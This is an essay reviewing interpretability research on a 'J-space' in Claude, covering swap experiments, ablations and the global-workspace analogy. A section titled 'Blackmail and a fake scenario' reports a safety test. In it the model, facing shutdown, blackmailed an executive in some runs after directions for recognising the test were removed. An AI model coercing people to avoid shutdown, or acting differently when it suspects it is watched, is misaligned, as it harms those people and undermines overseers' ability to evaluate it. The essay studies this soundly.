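Psychologists often treat information as conscious if a person can report it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something comparable in Claude, namely directions that make the model inclined to produce a particular word at some point, though not necessarily the next one. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, begins with a small change to the activation list h at one layer and measures its effect on the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

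J = average of (change in the final activation list) / (small change in h)

A Jacobian is the table of numbers that this division gives when both quantities are lists. The J-lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × rescale(J × h)

Here W is the table the model normally uses to turn its final list into scores for the next token. Averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one text, so that each word gets a direction that promotes it in general. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

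For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gave "spider" a high score in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then ran several kinds of test in which they swapped one word's direction for another's:

| Swap | Result |
|---|---|
| The sport or other item the model had chosen to name, for another of the same kind | The new item was among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
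| An unstated step, such as "spider" for "ant" | The matching answer, such as 6 instead of 8, came first in 70% of 50 questions for Sonnet 4.5 |
| "France" for "China", and similar swaps, in questions about capitals, languages and so on | The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong |
| "Spanish" for "French" while the model read Spanish | It named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author, but continued the passage in Spanish |
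| A character count in the forties for one in the sixties | The stated count changed from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same place |

The experiment with unstated steps has a good control for the possibility that the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8", so that swapping it would change the answer without any intermediate step. If that were so, swapping "spider" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" directly, but it took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth.

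Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether directions outside the J-space could change the model's answers. They made a direction for each unstated step without using the J-lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, where a probe would mainly have found the concept, changed the answer in 28%. When they held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, that figure fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

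### Which tests could have failed

As Dehaene and Naccache write, reportability is "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". A direction chosen for its average effect on later words ought to affect what the model reports, so the test with sports mostly confirms that the J-lens works. The same problem affects one of the structural tests. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model broadcasts the contents of the J-lens directions. But we would expect some extra amplification of any directions selected for their influence on later layers.

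The results for unstated steps and for Spanish are more informative because they could have come out differently. A direction that promotes the word "spider" also changed a calculation about legs, when it might have affected only the word. Swapping "Spanish" didn't change the language the model wrote in, though the model could have used the same state to name a language and to write in it.

Gurnee and colleagues summarise this pattern by saying that the J-space supports flexible thinking but not automatic processing. They concede that this division isn't always intuitive, and suggest that researchers could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. That definition would make their summary true whatever the experiments showed, just as theta became the definition of planning in rats. The summary is testable only if researchers classify the tasks as flexible or automatic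 before removing the J-space.

They removed much of it by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still did well at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at trivia, translation, summaries, sonnets and questions that need an unstated step. Most of the tasks it still did well at let it choose from a few options or copy from the prompt, while the others required it to produce its own answer. That difference might explain the results, as might a division between automatic and flexible tasks.

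The J-space might therefore matter more for producing an answer than for reasoning towards one. Gurnee and colleagues tried to rule this out by sparing the words the model was about to write, and the Spanish continuation shows that writing doesn't always depend on the swapped state. A further test would be to make the two-step questions multiple choice, with four options each. If the model could then answer them without its J-space, it would be wrong to describe what it had lost as reasoning. Anthropic's public summary goes further than the paper, stating that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

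### Blackmail and a fake scenario

The J-lens gives researchers single words, which they have to interpret. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's emails, where it read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues describe this as the model considering coercion. But the same words would also fit a model that understood the situation but had no plan to act on it. In 180 runs without an intervention, the model never attempted blackmail.

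The J-lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed 28 directions of this kind, the model stated that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This supports reading "fake" as a recognition of the test that affected the model's behaviour, especially if removing 28 unrelated directions has no such effect. Testing the reading of "leverage" would require a separate experiment that removes its direction in the runs where the model does attempt blackmail. If the model's behaviour stayed the same, the word would describe the emails better than the model's intentions.

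### What "global workspace" brings with it

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that work mostly independently, and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a version based on neurons. In their theory, cells with long connections spread the selected information across the cortex, loops of activity sustain it, and the workspace holds only a little at a time. Information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing change that they call ignition.

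Using the theory's name for the J-space suggests that it has all of these features, but the evidence for each differs. The swaps with France and China are evidence that information in the J-space is available to many processes. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate, specialised processors. A transformer also has no loops within the computation of a single token, though its successive layers could do some of what loops do, and it can read its own earlier words.

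The J-space has a limited capacity, but the estimate depends on how researchers count. About 25 word directions are active at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. But many of these directions are related, such as "whale" and "ocean" after the word "shark". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. This limit matters less than it would in a person, because attention heads can retrieve what the model computed at earlier tokens.

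Dehaene and Naccache wrote that ignition had yet to be fully demonstrated and proposed a test with stimuli of gradually increasing strength. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment of this sort. They replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries:

input = (1 − α) × (list for country B) + α × (list for country A)

As α rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers changed gradually. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where the J-space also begins to carry meaningful content, the activations jumped from representing one country to representing the other. The experiment could have contradicted the theory, so it is stronger evidence than another example of a word the J-lens picked up. But the jump appeared in the activations as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found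 similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers of networks, so networks may commonly classify ambiguous input this way, with or without a workspace.

The name also raises the question of consciousness. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something is the same as its having entered the workspace, so accepting the label for Claude would go a long way towards accepting that Claude is conscious in their sense. They still advise caution, partly because Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that their work does not show whether Claude has such experience.

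In one experiment, removing part of the J-space made the model describe itself in a flat, mechanical way, with much less language about feeling and experience. It had the same effect on the model's description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The intervention changed how the model writes about experience in general, so the result provides no particular support for the model's reports about its own experience.

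Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to check the findings. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on a model with public weights, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Anthropic invited these commentaries, and Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts and questions with Lindsey while writing theirs, so they are informed but not entirely independent. *JLence* is a separate reimplementation for small Qwen and Gemma models that runs on a laptop.

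*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-space is picking up something significant "whether or not it is analogous to a global workspace". It grants that the hypothesis made useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into analysis done after the results are known. It seems right to separate the experimental findings from the analogy, because another laboratory can confirm every swap on another model without settling whether the J-space should be named after a theory about brains.

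The table sets the four claims side by side, with the two from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in separate columns.

| Step | Planning a rhyme | Adding 36 and 59 | Noticing a planted concept | Having a global workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Features at the line break | Features active during the sum | The model's report after a known change | Directions with a large average effect on later words |
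| Source of the label | Texts for "rabbit", timing and effects for "planned" | Responses to 10,000 sums | The prompt that produced the direction, and the everyday idea of introspection | The model's vocabulary for single directions, a theory of the brain for the whole |
| Evidence of use | Suppression changed the middle and end of the line | A swap changed the year in a citation | Reports changed with the activations in some trials | Swaps changed answers to many kinds of question |
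| What the interventions exclude | A simple push towards the last word | A feature that responds only to written sums | Reports that never depend on the activations | A "spider" direction that works only by containing the answer |
| Remaining rivals | Candidates that compete until the end of the line | Carrying, if the swap is the only evidence | A general alarm followed by a guess | A role in producing answers rather than in reasoning |
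| Content | The word "rabbit" or the animal | Last digits of a sum, in arithmetic and elsewhere | The concept, or only a disturbance | A word the model tends to produce, which may not match the state's role |
| Outside checks | Goodfire, on the method only | Goodfire, on the method only | Lederman and Mahowald, in open models | Nanda, for some findings in an open-weight model |
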